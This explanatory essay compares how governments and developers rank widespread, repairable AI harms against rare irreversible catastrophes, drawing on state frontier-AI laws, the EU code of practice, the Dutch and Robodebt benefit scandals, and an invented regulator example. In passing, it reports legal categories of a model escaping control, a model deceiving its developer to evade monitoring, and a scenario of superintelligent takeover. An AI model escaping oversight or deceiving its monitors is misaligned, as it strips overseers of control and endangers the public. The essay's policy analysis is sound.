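# Ranking widespread, recoverable AI harms against rare, irreversible catastrophes

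## What has to be ranked, and why the ranking is disputed

Governments, companies and funders have to decide which AI harms to deal with first. AI systems already contribute to fraud, discriminatory decisions and breaches of privacy. These harms affect many people, but the damage is usually at least partly repairable. Some researchers and executives think more capable systems could cause mass death, human extinction or a permanent loss of self-government. No AI system has caused such a catastrophe, and nobody could reverse one. Because money, staff and legislative time are limited, work on one kind of harm may take resources from the other, and people have long disagreed about which gets too little.

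### The terms

Severity is how bad a harm would be if it happened, and likelihood is the chance that it happens within a stated period, such as a year. "A serious risk" can mean a probable one or a terrible one, and nobody can check a ranking that doesn't separate the two. Reversibility is how fully, how quickly and at what cost someone can restore the situation that existed before the harm. It comes in degrees. A bank can refund a stolen sum within days, a court may need years to clear a person's name, and nobody can restore a life. Human rights texts call the absence of reversibility "irremediability".

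An ongoing harm, such as biased hiring or lending, is one that AI systems already cause often and to many people, and that people usually describe as repairable. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm from AI, lists 219 incidents under discrimination and toxicity and 283 under malicious actors and misuse. These counts are rough because software sorted the incidents under a provisional scheme. They also don't measure how many people were harmed, since a car crash and a lending model that turned down thousands of applicants may each count as one incident. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a textbook chapter on AI safety, say only that individual and local AI harms already affect somewhere between thousands and hundreds of thousands of people.

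An irreversible catastrophe is a very large-scale event whose main losses cannot be restored. Real examples have to come from outside AI, such as the 1918 influenza pandemic, which killed 50 to 100 million people, and the Black Death, which killed about a third of Europe's population. Grey and Segerie cite both but define their terms differently. They call a risk "catastrophic" if it affects roughly a tenth of the world's population but still allows eventual recovery, and "existential" if it rules out recovery by ending humanity or permanently crippling its prospects. Their definitions concern whether civilization recovers, as Europe's population did after the plague, and by that standard very few disasters are irreversible. The broader definition used here counts every mass death as irreversible because the people killed cannot be brought back. It suits a public authority, whose duties are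 to particular people.

Scale and irreversibility are separate properties, though the examples that come to mind tend to have both. Fraud that takes a few thousand dollars from each of several hundred thousand people is a large-scale harm, but in principle banks or courts could return every victim's money. A single wrongful death is small in scale, but no compensation can reverse it. In January 2026 Google and Character.ai, the maker of a role-playing chatbot, agreed to settle a wrongful death suit brought by Megan Garcia, whose 14-year-old son, a heavy user of the chatbot, died by suicide. Homeland Security News Wire's *How Should AI Be Regulated?* gives the case as one of its two opening examples of AI harm. The settlement is not a finding that the chatbot caused his death.

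A grid by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, which Grey and Segerie reproduce, separates how many people a harm affects from how badly it affects each of them. The first axis is scope, which runs from a single person through a region or group to nearly all future generations. The second is intensity, which runs from "imperceptible" through "endurable" to "crushing", a level that includes death and any permanent and drastic loss in the quality of life. The fraud wave is wide in scope but endurable for most victims, while the death is crushing but limited to one person. Bostrom uses "severity" for the intensity axis alone, which is narrower than the usual sense of how bad a harm is. The grid also doesn't measure reversibility separately, because permanence is only one part of what makes a harm crushing.

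### Who ranks, and what hangs on it

Legislators rank harms when they decide which events a law covers. The EU's AI Act and California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, known as SB 53, both require developers to report certain incidents to the authorities, but Time notes that only the most serious or safety-critical ones meet the reporting threshold. For other incidents, the authorities depend on complaints, other laws and the press. Journalists cover only some incidents, and not all of that coverage reaches the AI Incident Database. If nobody has to report a harm because it ranks low, it will look rare in the official figures and may be ranked low again.

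Regulators then rank harms within the law they are given, when they choose which complaints to investigate and where to send inspectors. Developers rank them when they decide what to test a model for before release. Developers' public warnings about catastrophe are a poor guide to how much they prepare for it. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on extreme risks, graded companies separately on current harms and existential safety in its summer 2025 AI Safety Index, which Grey and Segerie reproduce, and no company scored above a D on existential safety.

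Funders face a more direct constraint, because a research grant goes to one project or another. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) accepted that highly capable AI could pose extreme risks but still argued for addressing more urgent harms first, especially as researchers face tighter resources.

One could try to avoid ranking harms by size. A legal scholar writing in Homeland Security News Wire proposes starting with the interests that AI systems can threaten, such as privacy, autonomy, equality and safety, and deriving legal duties from those. This would at least keep discrimination from being overlooked because it kills nobody. But an agency with forty investigators would still have to set priorities when deciding how many of them work on equality and how many on safety.

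### The dispute of autumn 2026

On September 8, 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon announced he was leaving Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude. He wrote that Anthropic and its rival OpenAI were racing toward self-improving superintelligence and gambling with people's lives. His colleague Evan Hubinger publicly agreed and put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10 percent. Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* reports that Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on AI, called this estimate "not unreasonable" on British television the following day. Within a week, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX had joined the calls for a slowdown. The data scientist David Shor, cited in The Nation's *The Real AI Threat Is Already Here*, found that 64 percent of voters think it very or somewhat likely that AI could threaten humanity's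 survival.

Critics charge that talk of extinction draws attention and law away from the harms AI already causes, which benefits the companies responsible. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, called such talk "a highly convenient way to not address the already known harms". Applied to the ranking, their objection is that a scale based on irreversibility and catastrophic size will by design put fraud, discrimination and the erosion of rights near the bottom, however many people they hurt.

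Defenders of putting catastrophes first answer that a society can learn from ordinary harms and improve its safeguards, but can't do so after extinction, so prevention deserves priority even when the probability is low. They add that supporting a law about catastrophes implies no judgment about the importance of other harms. Scott Wiener, the California legislator behind SB 53, says in the interview *Scott Wiener on his fight to make Big Tech disclose AI’s dangers* that the law was never meant to cover every risk, and that other bills have dealt with discrimination, job loss, deepfakes and scams.

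Much of the autumn's argument was about motives. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises Donald Trump on AI, accused Anthropic of spreading fear in order to capture its regulators, and the radical writer Richard Seymour, from the opposite end of politics, also saw corporate hype. Big Technology's *It’s Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation* makes a decent case against this reading. Such warnings would be very bad marketing, because they invite hearings and pauses when the companies need fast growth to justify their valuations. The article also holds that any percentage for extinction is guesswork. Both claims can be true, but neither settles the ranking, because a warning's sincerity doesn't determine its accuracy. Lennard also sets aside what the executives believe.

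The complaint about design predates this quarrel and does not depend on anyone's sincerity. In 2023 hundreds of researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI beside pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. An opinion article in Scientific American argued that corporate labs' research reports misdirected regulators toward imaginary scenarios. Jack Stilgoe, who studies science policy at University College London, made a similar objection in the 2026 round. In a passage quoted by Prospect, he wrote that if regulations rest on "a future fantasy", "we lose sight of where the real power lies" and give up on governing the technology that exists.

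The objection has influenced legislatures. Members of Congress wrote a letter opposing an earlier AI safety bill of Wiener's, partly over workplace displacement. Wiener called their argument "bad-faith whataboutism", according to The New Republic's *Risk Assessment*, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill and set up a working group, whose report later informed SB 53. Wiener has a point, because a bill's silence on job loss is no reason to reject its provisions on bioweapons. The members' argument would have been stronger if they had shown that the bill would divert attention or money that workers needed. Either side would need evidence to show whether work on catastrophes crowds out other work in this way.

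*Congress Should Pass AI Law to Reassure the Public* (Schonander and MacCarthy, 2026) proposes two separate laws, one on frontier models and catastrophic risk and the other on algorithmic decision tools and consumer harms, which would avoid ranking the two groups against each other. This would address the complaint that a single severity scale leads to the neglect of everything below its top level, but it would not determine how much money each law gets.

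Whether the critics are right also depends on the ranking's purpose. A ranking underweights a harm if it gives that harm less weight than its stated aims call for. By that test, SB 53 does not underweight scams, because it aims to address catastrophic risk. An agency charged with protecting the public from all AI harms could fairly be accused of underweighting scams if it adopted SB 53's focus as its general order of priorities.

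The two camps are not neatly divided by whether the harms they worry about are repairable. The Nation bases its case on war, particularly Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham's 2024 report that the Israeli military used an AI tool called Lavender to draw up lists of people to kill in Gaza. Such deaths are happening now and are irreversible. The magazine also concedes that the researchers' fears "can't be completely dismissed as fearmongering", and wants governments to nationalize AI companies and build an international nonproliferation system.

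### An invented regulator

The following example, including all its figures, is invented to show how each choice affects a ranking. A national regulator serves 50 million people and is responsible for addressing three harms from AI.

| Harm | Who suffers it | Loss | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 400,000 victims a year | $2,500 each, $1bn in all | Occurs every year |
| Wrong benefit decisions | 30,000 households a year | $4,000 each, $120m in all; for 300 of the households, also a loss that money cannot undo | Occurs every year |
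| Catastrophe | 500,000 people, in a single event | Their lives | Between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000 a year, depending on the adviser |

Fraud and wrong benefit decisions are ongoing harms, but a small share of the losses from wrong benefit decisions are irreversible. One household in a hundred suffers a loss that back payment cannot repair, such as an illness that became permanent while the household lacked money for treatment. These losses are not visible in an average of $4,000 per household.

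The catastrophe would kill one person in a hundred, far below Grey and Segerie's threshold for catastrophic risk, which is a tenth of the world's population. The defenders' argument about learning holds in full only for extinction. Here 49.5 million people would survive and could change the rules, although they could not bring back the dead.

The advisers' estimates differ by a factor of 100, and even the highest is low compared with figures in the public dispute. That estimate is an annual chance of 1 in 1,000, or about 1 percent over ten years, while Hubinger put the chance that everyone dies at above 10 percent over the same period.

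The regulator now has to make several choices that can change the order of the three harms even though the figures stay the same. It has to set a severity threshold, such as a number of deaths or a sum of money, below which a rule does not apply. Some statutes already do this. It has to judge how reversible each harm is and decide how to add up losses that fall on many people. Then it needs a decision rule. It can multiply each loss by its probability, give one kind of harm strict priority, or take precautions before the likelihood is known. It must then rate both kinds of harm on one scale and, finally, divide its money and staff between them.

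## Choosing what counts as severe: thresholds that only catastrophes meet

A regulator first chooses a threshold for severity. California, New York and Illinois have chosen the same one, and OpenAI has adopted most of it in its own rules. The EU uses no number, but its list of risks that every developer must assess still leaves out discrimination.

### Fifty people or a billion dollars

SB 53 requires the developers of the most advanced models to plan for "catastrophic risk" and publish their plans. The law (archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to causing more than $1 billion in lost or damaged property. The harm must arise from "a single incident" in which the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological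 or nuclear weapon, escapes the control of its developer or user, or acts without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or to a crime such as murder, extortion or theft.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) repeat this definition almost word for word. New York adds that a fall in share value does not count as lost property. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final New York version on March 27, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois developers must publish their safety plans from 2028.

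California and New York both halved the number of people who must be killed or badly hurt, but kept the $1 billion threshold. An earlier version of SB 53 required more than 100 people, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. New York's original act required at least 100, and the amended version adopted California's 50, according to *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), a comparison by the law firm Cooley. Because meeting either threshold is enough, the change raised the implied equivalent of each person killed or badly hurt from $10 million to $20 million. The legislators may not have meant this as a valuation. They also didn't adjust the threshold for population, although Illinois has about a third as many people as California.

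All three laws list "theft by false pretense" among the crimes that count, so a model that swindled people on its own initiative could in principle create a catastrophic risk. But it would have to take more than $1 billion in a single incident, and none of the laws defines "single incident". A lawyer could argue that one automated campaign against hundreds of thousands of people is a single incident, but the developer's lawyer would surely argue that each theft is a separate one. The laws also cover only models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, which few developers can afford, so a scam that runs on a smaller model falls outside them no matter how much it steals.

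The duty to report incidents has a lower threshold. A developer must report a loss of control that causes a single death or bodily injury, and must also report if someone steals or alters a model's weights (the numbers that determine its output) and a person is hurt as a result. If a model deceives the developer to get around monitoring, the developer must report it when the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, even if nobody was hurt. California allows 15 days for a report, and New York and Illinois allow 72 hours. Legislators were evidently willing to waive the minimum number of victims where a small event might warn of a very large one, but they made no similar exception for small events that happen constantly.

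California has also made the severity threshold less likely to change than the rest of the law. Its Department of Technology must recommend every year whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and of the developers the law covers, but it does not have to consider the definition of catastrophic risk. The responsible offices in New York and Illinois can recommend changes to any part of their states' laws in their annual reports.

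None of the three definitions tests for reversibility. A theft of $1.1 billion from one bank would probably meet the threshold even if the police recovered the money within a week, while one wrongful death would not. The objection that severity scales favor irreversible harm therefore does not quite fit these laws. They exclude fraud and discrimination because of the single-incident rule and the short list of conduct, which can also exclude irreversible harms. If a chatbot contributed to sixty suicides in separate homes over a year, no single incident would come near fifty deaths. The laws also exempt lawful activity of the federal government, so lawful use of an AI targeting tool by the US military would not count, however many people died.

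### Developers' own lines

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, as of May 2026, uses nearly the same figures as the state laws. It covers risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 fatalities or to $1 billion in property damage or losses from a single incident. The laws also count serious injuries, and the framework includes these risks in a wider class. A company that must report to the states by this measure has an obvious reason to organize its own work around it.

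OpenAI also has an older, more demanding standard in the second version of its *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, which reserves "severe harm" for the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Anthropic chose figures of the same order in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023, and has revised the policy several times since. With thresholds this high, the single-incident rule hardly matters for fraud, because a country losing $1 billion a year to fraud would need a century to reach $100 billion, the lowest sum that could qualify.

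In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI said it tracks capabilities most closely when their risks are plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and "instantaneous or irremediable". Because of the "or", a harm that people could repair still meets the last criterion if it arrives all at once. Ordinary fraud is plausible and measurable, but it isn't severe enough, and it may not count as "net new" because people committed fraud for centuries without AI. The "net new" criterion makes sense for a company deciding what dangers its next model might add, but it is a poor guide for a public authority, because victims need protection from old crimes as much as from new ones.

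The same revision shows that a company can reclassify a harm that hasn't changed. Fortune's *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025) reported that the company no longer treated mass manipulation as a critical risk. OpenAI instead handled persuasion through its usage rules and investigations of misuse. Three months later, the EU made harmful manipulation one of four risks that every company signing its code must assess.

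### How discrimination left the EU's compulsory list

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It defines this as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The risk must have a significant effect on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale through the companies and products that rely on a model. The definition sets no minimum number of deaths or financial loss.

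A definition that names both reach and fundamental rights seems well suited to harms that are individually small but very common. The dispute arose when independent experts appointed by the European Commission turned it into a voluntary code of practice. Early drafts required every signatory to assess the risk of large-scale discrimination. By the third draft, in March 2025, discrimination had moved to an optional list, leaving four compulsory risks. Civil society groups objected that month, and so did members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act. The lawmakers argued that a code of practice could not narrow a law that the EU's legislators had already agreed.

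The final July 2025 text of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* kept the four risks: loss of control, cyber offence, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Signatories must also list other risks that could be systemic, drawing on examples that still include rights such as non-discrimination, privacy and freedom of expression, as well as economic security and non-consensual intimate images. They then analyze each risk and decide whether it is systemic. A developer therefore has to consider discrimination but can conclude that it needs no further assessment, which it cannot do for bioweapons.

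When a developer analyzes a candidate risk, the Code treats three characteristics from the Act's definition as essential: the risk is specific to high-impact capabilities, significantly affects the EU market and can spread at scale. Six others contribute but are not essential. One is that the risk is "difficult or impossible to reverse", which covers permanent changes and those that take extraordinary effort, resources or time to repair. Another is that the risk grows with the model's reach. A risk can therefore be systemic without being irreversible. The bigger obstacle to classifying discrimination as a systemic risk is the requirement that the risk be specific to the most advanced capabilities.

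The Code's rules on serious incidents are considerably more generous to everyday harms. They set these deadlines for a first report, which run from the day the developer learns that its model was involved:

| What the model led to, directly or indirectly | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days |
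| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights | 15 days |

A single death is enough to require a report, and so is a single breach of the laws on fundamental rights. The deadlines do not strictly follow irreversibility, since a death cannot be reversed and yet the developer has ten days to report it. Disruptions to power grids and thefts of model weights probably have shorter deadlines because they can cause further harm within hours if nobody warns other people. Discrimination may never trigger a report, because a rejected applicant rarely knows that a model played a part, let alone which one, and so the developer may not learn of the case. Under the European Commission's text, signatories are to look for incidents in press reports, research papers and incident databases, which should help with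 cases that someone has already noticed.

A developer that sets discrimination aside also takes some legal risk, because following the Code does not conclusively prove compliance with the Act, and the Commission could decide that the Act requires more. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties only since August 2026, so it is too early to know how it will treat a risk assessment that omits discrimination.

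### Whether other laws cover the rest

Yoshua Bengio, Marietje Schaake and the other chairs and vice-chairs who led the drafting explained their reading of the Act in a statement that accompanies the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online edition of the Code. They said a core part of the definition of systemic risk is that it is specific to frontier capabilities. They had assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have to comply, and they urged the Commission to limit the duties to such risks. Their immediate worry was the number of companies, since the Act's computing threshold might soon cover hundreds of models. The same reading also explains the list of risks, because a small, old model can be used to reject job applicants unfairly but probably can't help anyone design a pathogen.

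This is a reasonable reading of one half of the definition. The other half mentions fundamental rights, and those words would be pointless if no threat to rights could be specific to advanced capabilities. Mass surveillance is a clear example of such a threat, because a model that can read and cross-reference millions of private messages can do work that used to require a huge staff. The case for hiring bias is weaker but still has some merit. If thousands of employers use tools built on one model, the same flaw can shut the same person out of all of them, which a local employer's prejudice could never do. The drafters could have kept this large-scale version on the compulsory list and left ordinary bias to other laws.

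The second reason for a narrow list is that those other laws already exist. According to the Code's recitals, other EU laws complement it, and New York's act leaves all duties under other laws in place. These provisions preserve existing protections without adding any, so the argument depends on whether the existing laws reach the people who can prevent the harm.

For discrimination, existing laws mostly apply to the organization that makes the decision. An employer that rejects candidates because of their ethnicity breaks the law whether a manager or a program did the sorting. Once they apply, the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems will bind the companies that supply or use AI for hiring, lending and public benefits. Older laws can sometimes reach suppliers too. In 2024 a federal judge in California let an applicant sue Workday, which sells screening software, on the theory that it had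 acted as the employers' agent. That theory would be harder to apply to the developer of a general-purpose model that another company turns into a hiring product, because the developer is one step further from the employer.

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive comes closer to covering model developers because it treats software as a product. It applies to products that go on sale from December 2026 and provides compensation for death, injury, damaged property and lost data. Its recitals rule out claims based only on pure economic loss, breach of privacy or discrimination, which are the ongoing harms at issue here.

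How much these gaps matter depends on who is best placed to act. A developer can't see how a benefits office uses its model or what happened to the families it turned down. The office can check its own decisions, and a court can order it to pay, so the law is probably aimed at the right party, although victims still have to discover the error and bring a case. Fraud statutes apply to the person who committed the fraud, but they do little for victims if nobody can find that person, who may be abroad, using a false name, and have spent the money. The model's developer is a known company that can refuse suspicious requests, close accounts and look for patterns across many users. A law requiring developers to do so would fill a gap, since none of the three states' catastrophe laws does this for fraud below $1 billion.

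The claim that other laws cover ongoing harms is fairly accurate for discriminatory decisions by identifiable organizations, but much less so for fraud. It also depends on legislators being free to write those laws. Illinois has combined its catastrophe law with a ban on local AI regulation (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026), so a city that considers the state's protection against smaller harms inadequate may now be unable to add its own.

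### A change of remit in Britain

In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Ministers said it would study how people could use AI for chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The institute also gained a criminal misuse team that works with the Home Office.

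Ministers drew the line at security and crime, which kept fraud on the government's list of serious risks and took bias off it. Fraud is common and at least partly repairable, so this was not another case of catastrophes pushing out everyday harms. A society could instead have drawn the line by the number of victims, or by whether anyone could undo the damage, but neither would have separated fraud from discrimination so neatly.

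The institute only studies and tests models. It has no regulation to enforce, as the chairs and vice-chairs observe in the Future of Life Institute's edition of the Code. British equality and data protection law applied to biased systems before the change and still does, but Britain lost expert attention to bias. The institute is one of the few public bodies with the staff and access to examine a leading model before its release. If it is not looking for bias, the equality regulator will have less evidence when it needs some.

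### The line applied to the invented regulator

Suppose the regulator adopts a simplified version of the American threshold, without the states' extra conditions about the kind of model and conduct. It will act on any event that kills or seriously injures at least 50 people or costs at least $1 billion. It then tries applying the same figures to each harm's total losses over a year.

| Harm | Event by event | Over a whole year |
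|---|---|---|
| Fraud | $2,500 per victim: below the line | $1bn: reaches the line |
| Wrong benefit decisions | $4,000 per household: below the line | $120m, but 300 losses that money cannot undo: may reach the line |
| Catastrophe | 500,000 deaths: above the line | 500,000 deaths if it happens in that year: above the line |

When the regulator judges each event separately, only the catastrophe qualifies, with 10,000 times the required number of deaths. No single fraud comes close. A gang that defrauded a thousand people would have taken $2.5 million, or 0.25% of the required sum. Yet fraud as a whole costs the required sum every year and ten times that sum over a decade. The regulator has excluded fraud only because the losses are spread over many separate events.

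A per-event threshold favors single catastrophes, because it can miss a large harm only when that harm is spread across many small events. If the regulator used the threshold to set its priorities, it would underweight fraud even with accurate figures.

Whether harms count as one event can also depend on an engineer's choices. If one faulty software update caused all 30,000 wrong benefit decisions, the regulator might treat them as a single event, which would meet the threshold if 50 of the 300 irreparable losses were serious illnesses. If many small faults in different offices caused the same errors and the same illnesses, no single event would meet it.

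Single-event thresholds still make sense in laws that bind developers. New York and Illinois start their 72-hour reporting clock when a developer learns enough to believe that an incident has occurred, but harm that adds up over a year has no single moment of discovery. A developer also can't know what scammers did with its competitors' models. The regulator can collect figures from banks, courts and benefit offices and add them up at the end of the year. It would do better to keep the per-event threshold for urgent reports from companies and use annual totals to set its own priorities.

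That would put fraud on the list beside the catastrophe, but at exactly $1 billion it would not qualify under the American wording, which requires more than $1 billion. The benefit decisions are harder to classify. Their $120 million is far too little to qualify, so they would count only if the regulator accepts that what happened to the 300 households was as final as a serious injury.

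## Judging whether a harm can be undone

The regulator could not classify its wrong benefit decisions because "recoverable" is true of most of the households and false of 300. It can deal with this by dividing the judgment into four questions:

- For whom can the harm be undone: the person, the group or society?
- By when?
- At what cost, and to whom?
- Does repair in fact happen, or is it only possible?

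### Why the answers come apart

A society can recover from losses that no victim recovers from. If a factory fire kills thirty people in a town of 20,000, the town will probably have as many residents again within a year or two, but thirty families will still be missing someone. A harm can also last longer for a society than for the individuals affected. If a fake recording of a candidate misleads thousands of voters the night before an election, each of them can learn the truth the next day and suffer nothing more, but a candidate who would otherwise have lost may hold office for years.

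Groups can also lose more than their members complain about. When a lending model turns down creditworthy applicants from one district, the lender may correct every contested decision. Even then, fewer people in the district buy homes or open shops, and no individual complaint covers that loss.

Delay can make a repairable harm permanent. If a benefits office wrongly withholds a payment from a family, paying it two weeks later probably undoes the mistake, but after two years the family may already have lost its home.

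Malgieri and Santos (2025), in *Assessing the (severity of) impacts on fundamental rights*, cite the legal scholar Alessandro Mantelero, who judges severity partly by the effort needed to overcome a harm and reverse its effects. Someone has to make that effort, and undoing a victim's loss may only move it to other people. When a bank refunds a fraud victim, unless the police recover the money from the thief, the bank takes on the loss and will probably pass it on to its customers.

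A legal wrong and its results may also differ in how reversible they are, and Malgieri and Santos rate them separately. An agency reverses the wrong when it withdraws an unlawful decision, but that doesn't restore a job or marriage someone lost because of the decision.

### How existing rules judge it

The 2011 United Nations Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights tell companies how to judge the harm they do to people's rights: "Severity of impacts will be judged by their scale, scope and irremediable character." Scale means how grave the harm is, and scope means how many people it affects. The UN human rights office's guide to the Principles defines irremediability as "any limits on the ability to restore those affected" to a situation at least equivalent to the one they were in before the harm. Financial compensation matters only to the extent that it restores them to such a situation.

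Reversibility under this definition concerns the people harmed, not society. The Principles also say that a company that cannot deal with every impact at once should begin with those that are "most severe or where delayed response would make them irremediable". Because of the "or", a moderate harm that is about to become permanent can be dealt with alongside a graver one. An eviction due next week because of a benefit error would qualify, even though most benefit errors can be repaired.

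The Principles set no minimum number of victims, because they rank a company's impacts only against each other. They are less clear about whether a harm must be repaired in practice to count as remediable. They list common obstacles to redress, including legal costs, a shortage of lawyers and the lack of group claims, but under access to remedy rather than severity. The phrase "any limits" is broad enough to include a victim who cannot afford to sue, but a company that wants a low severity rating has little reason to read it that way.

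The EU's AI Act takes a stricter approach when the European Commission considers adding a use of AI to the high-risk list. Article 7(2) requires the Commission to weigh several criteria, including how easily someone could correct or reverse the system's outcome with available technical solutions. Under the same article, outcomes with an adverse impact on health, safety or fundamental rights "shall not be considered to be easily corrigible or reversible". The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended other parts of the Act but not this article.

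Under that rule, nobody can argue that discrimination in hiring is easily reversible because the applicant can apply elsewhere. Another criterion in the same article is whether existing EU law offers effective redress, but it excludes claims for damages, so the possibility of suing for money doesn't count in a system's favor. The reversibility rule protects ongoing harms from being dismissed, but it can't help the Commission decide which of them is worse, because neither a brief breach of privacy nor a death counts as easily reversible.

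Canadian federal departments must complete a questionnaire before they automate an administrative decision, and the resulting score places the system on one of four levels, from "little to no impact" to "very high impact". In May 2024, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat described decisions at the lowest level as "reversible and brief" and those at the highest as "irreversible and perpetual". Its current page, *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, lists duration and reversibility only as factors that affect the level, along with the system's context and data.

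The newer wording describes the arithmetic better. The twenty questions about impact, which include reversibility, contribute at most 52 of the 169 possible points, while questions about data can add 55. A system that got the worst score on every impact question and no other points would score 31 percent, which puts it on the second level, "moderate impact". Real systems also get points from other questions, but a system whose decisions permanently ruin people will not reach the top level for that reason alone.

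The instructions also tell departments to choose the lowest-scoring option if they don't know an answer. An office that has never followed up on its past mistakes may not know whether people recovered from them. Not knowing then lowers the score, even though the lack of follow-up is a reason to worry.

Researchers also disagree about how reversible harms are. Khan and Prithula (2026), in *In Quest of an Extensible Multi-Level Harm Taxonomy for Adversarial AI*, rank environmental harm as the least reversible of eleven categories. They rank financial or occupational harm, which includes both fraud and algorithmic discrimination against individuals, as the most reversible because restitution, new jobs, insurance or welfare can make up for most of it. Mekky, El Herraoui and colleagues (2025), in *HALF*, a framework for testing language models for bias, put recruitment in their most severe tier,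 alongside medicine, because biased outputs in such fields can do irreversible physical, legal or psychological harm to individuals.

Hiring bias thus comes near the bottom of one ranking and at the top of the other. Khan and Prithula look at what institutions can do about a type of harm. Mekky and colleagues look at how badly it can end for one person, and acknowledge that their tiers involve subjective judgment. Data on how many wrongly rejected applicants found comparable work, and how soon, would be more useful than either ranking.

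Khan and Prithula note that utilitarians treat reversibility as very important, but that it has little weight in rights-based ethics because a violation is wrong even if someone later remedies it. For example, an employer that discriminates and promptly pays compensation has still discriminated. This is a good reason not to treat a violation as permissible because it can be remedied, but whether victims can recover still matters when an agency with limited staff decides which violations to prevent first.

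### Two benefit scandals

The best evidence on whether harms get repaired comes from governments that wronged large numbers of people, admitted it and tried to make amends. For more than a decade until 2019, the Dutch tax administration wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as having abused childcare benefits. Parents who could not document that they had paid their own small share of childcare costs often had to pay back the whole benefit, sometimes tens of thousands of euros.

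From 2013, a self-learning model helped select which applications to check. The Dutch data protection authority found in 2020 that the administration had unlawfully used applicants' nationality to assess risk. The model was only part of the problem. Officials also pursued suspected fraud by hand, and the country's highest administrative court accepted the all-or-nothing repayment rule until October 2019.

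Australia's Robodebt scheme used simple automation, with no machine learning. The program took a person's annual income from tax records, divided it evenly over the year's 26 fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported to the benefits agency. Suppose a woman earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits. Averaging gave her an income of A$1,000 in every fortnight, including the thirteen in which she earned nothing. The program treated her accurate reports as false, and she had to prove she did not owe a debt.

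| | Netherlands | Australia |
|---|---|---|
| People | More than 40,000 parents recognized as victims | About 433,000 people with invalid debts |
| Money wrongly demanded | Often tens of thousands of euros per family | A$1.76bn, of which the government collected A$751m |
| Repayment and compensation | At least €30,000 per recognized parent | A$751m refunded and A$112m in compensation; a further A$475m agreed in 2025 |
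| Losses beyond money | 1,675 children placed outside the home from 2015 to 2021, cause disputed | Suicides, number unknown |
| Wait for general redress | About seven years for families whose benefits stopped in 2014 | About four years from the national launch in 2016 |

The Dutch count of children comes from Statistics Netherlands, and later counts exceeded 2,000. It covers victims' children whom the authorities placed in care for any reason. When the agency compared affected families with similar ones, it found no sign that the scandal had made child protection measures more likely, so the figure can't be used as a count of families that the scandal broke up. That comparison was an average, and the debt may still have been decisive for some families. Whatever the reason for the placement, a child who spent three years in care can't get those years back.

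The Australian figures are similarly uncertain. Catherine Holmes, who led the royal commission on Robodebt, heard from the mothers of two young men who had taken their own lives after the government pursued them for debts under the scheme. In her 2023 report, she was confident there had been other such deaths, but the government had no figure for them. Official data show that 2,030 people died after receiving a Robodebt letter between July 2016 and October 2018. Several hundred thousand people had received one, so many of these deaths would have occurred anyway.

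Both countries as a whole recovered fairly well. The Dutch cabinet resigned in January 2021, and the same prime minister led the next one. Australia stopped relying on income averaging in 2019, and the sums it repaid were small beside the national budget. The victims recovered much less fully. Australia's first A$112 million in compensation averaged less than A$300 for each of the 381,000 people who had paid, some of whom had been pursued by debt collectors for years. In the Netherlands, many parents were still waiting in 2025 for an assessment of their full losses.

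These cases are notorious, and most benefit errors surely end better, so they can't be used to estimate what share of victims suffer lasting harm. They are better evidence of how hard the harm is to repair. The responsible party was a solvent government that had records of whom it had charged and eventually accepted that it was wrong. Even so, redress took years of work by journalists, lawyers and members of parliament. Fraud victims rarely have such a defendant, so there is even less reason to assume that their losses are recoverable because they are financial.

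### How recoverable harms might add up to an irreversible one

Some researchers argue that harms that are individually repairable could together cause a loss that nobody can repair. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes two routes to an existential catastrophe, from which humanity could never recover. On the "decisive" route, an abrupt event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system, causes the catastrophe directly. On the "accumulative" route, smaller harms weaken a society over years until it collapses under a shock it could once have survived.

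Her example combines manipulation, insecure systems, surveillance, declining trust, economic disruption and violations of rights. The mechanism depends on how these harms affect each other. People who no longer believe official information are harder to protect during a cyberattack, and a government that has lost its tax base has less money to restore the power supply. A regulator that assessed each harm alone would find each one repairable and miss the growing danger from their combination.

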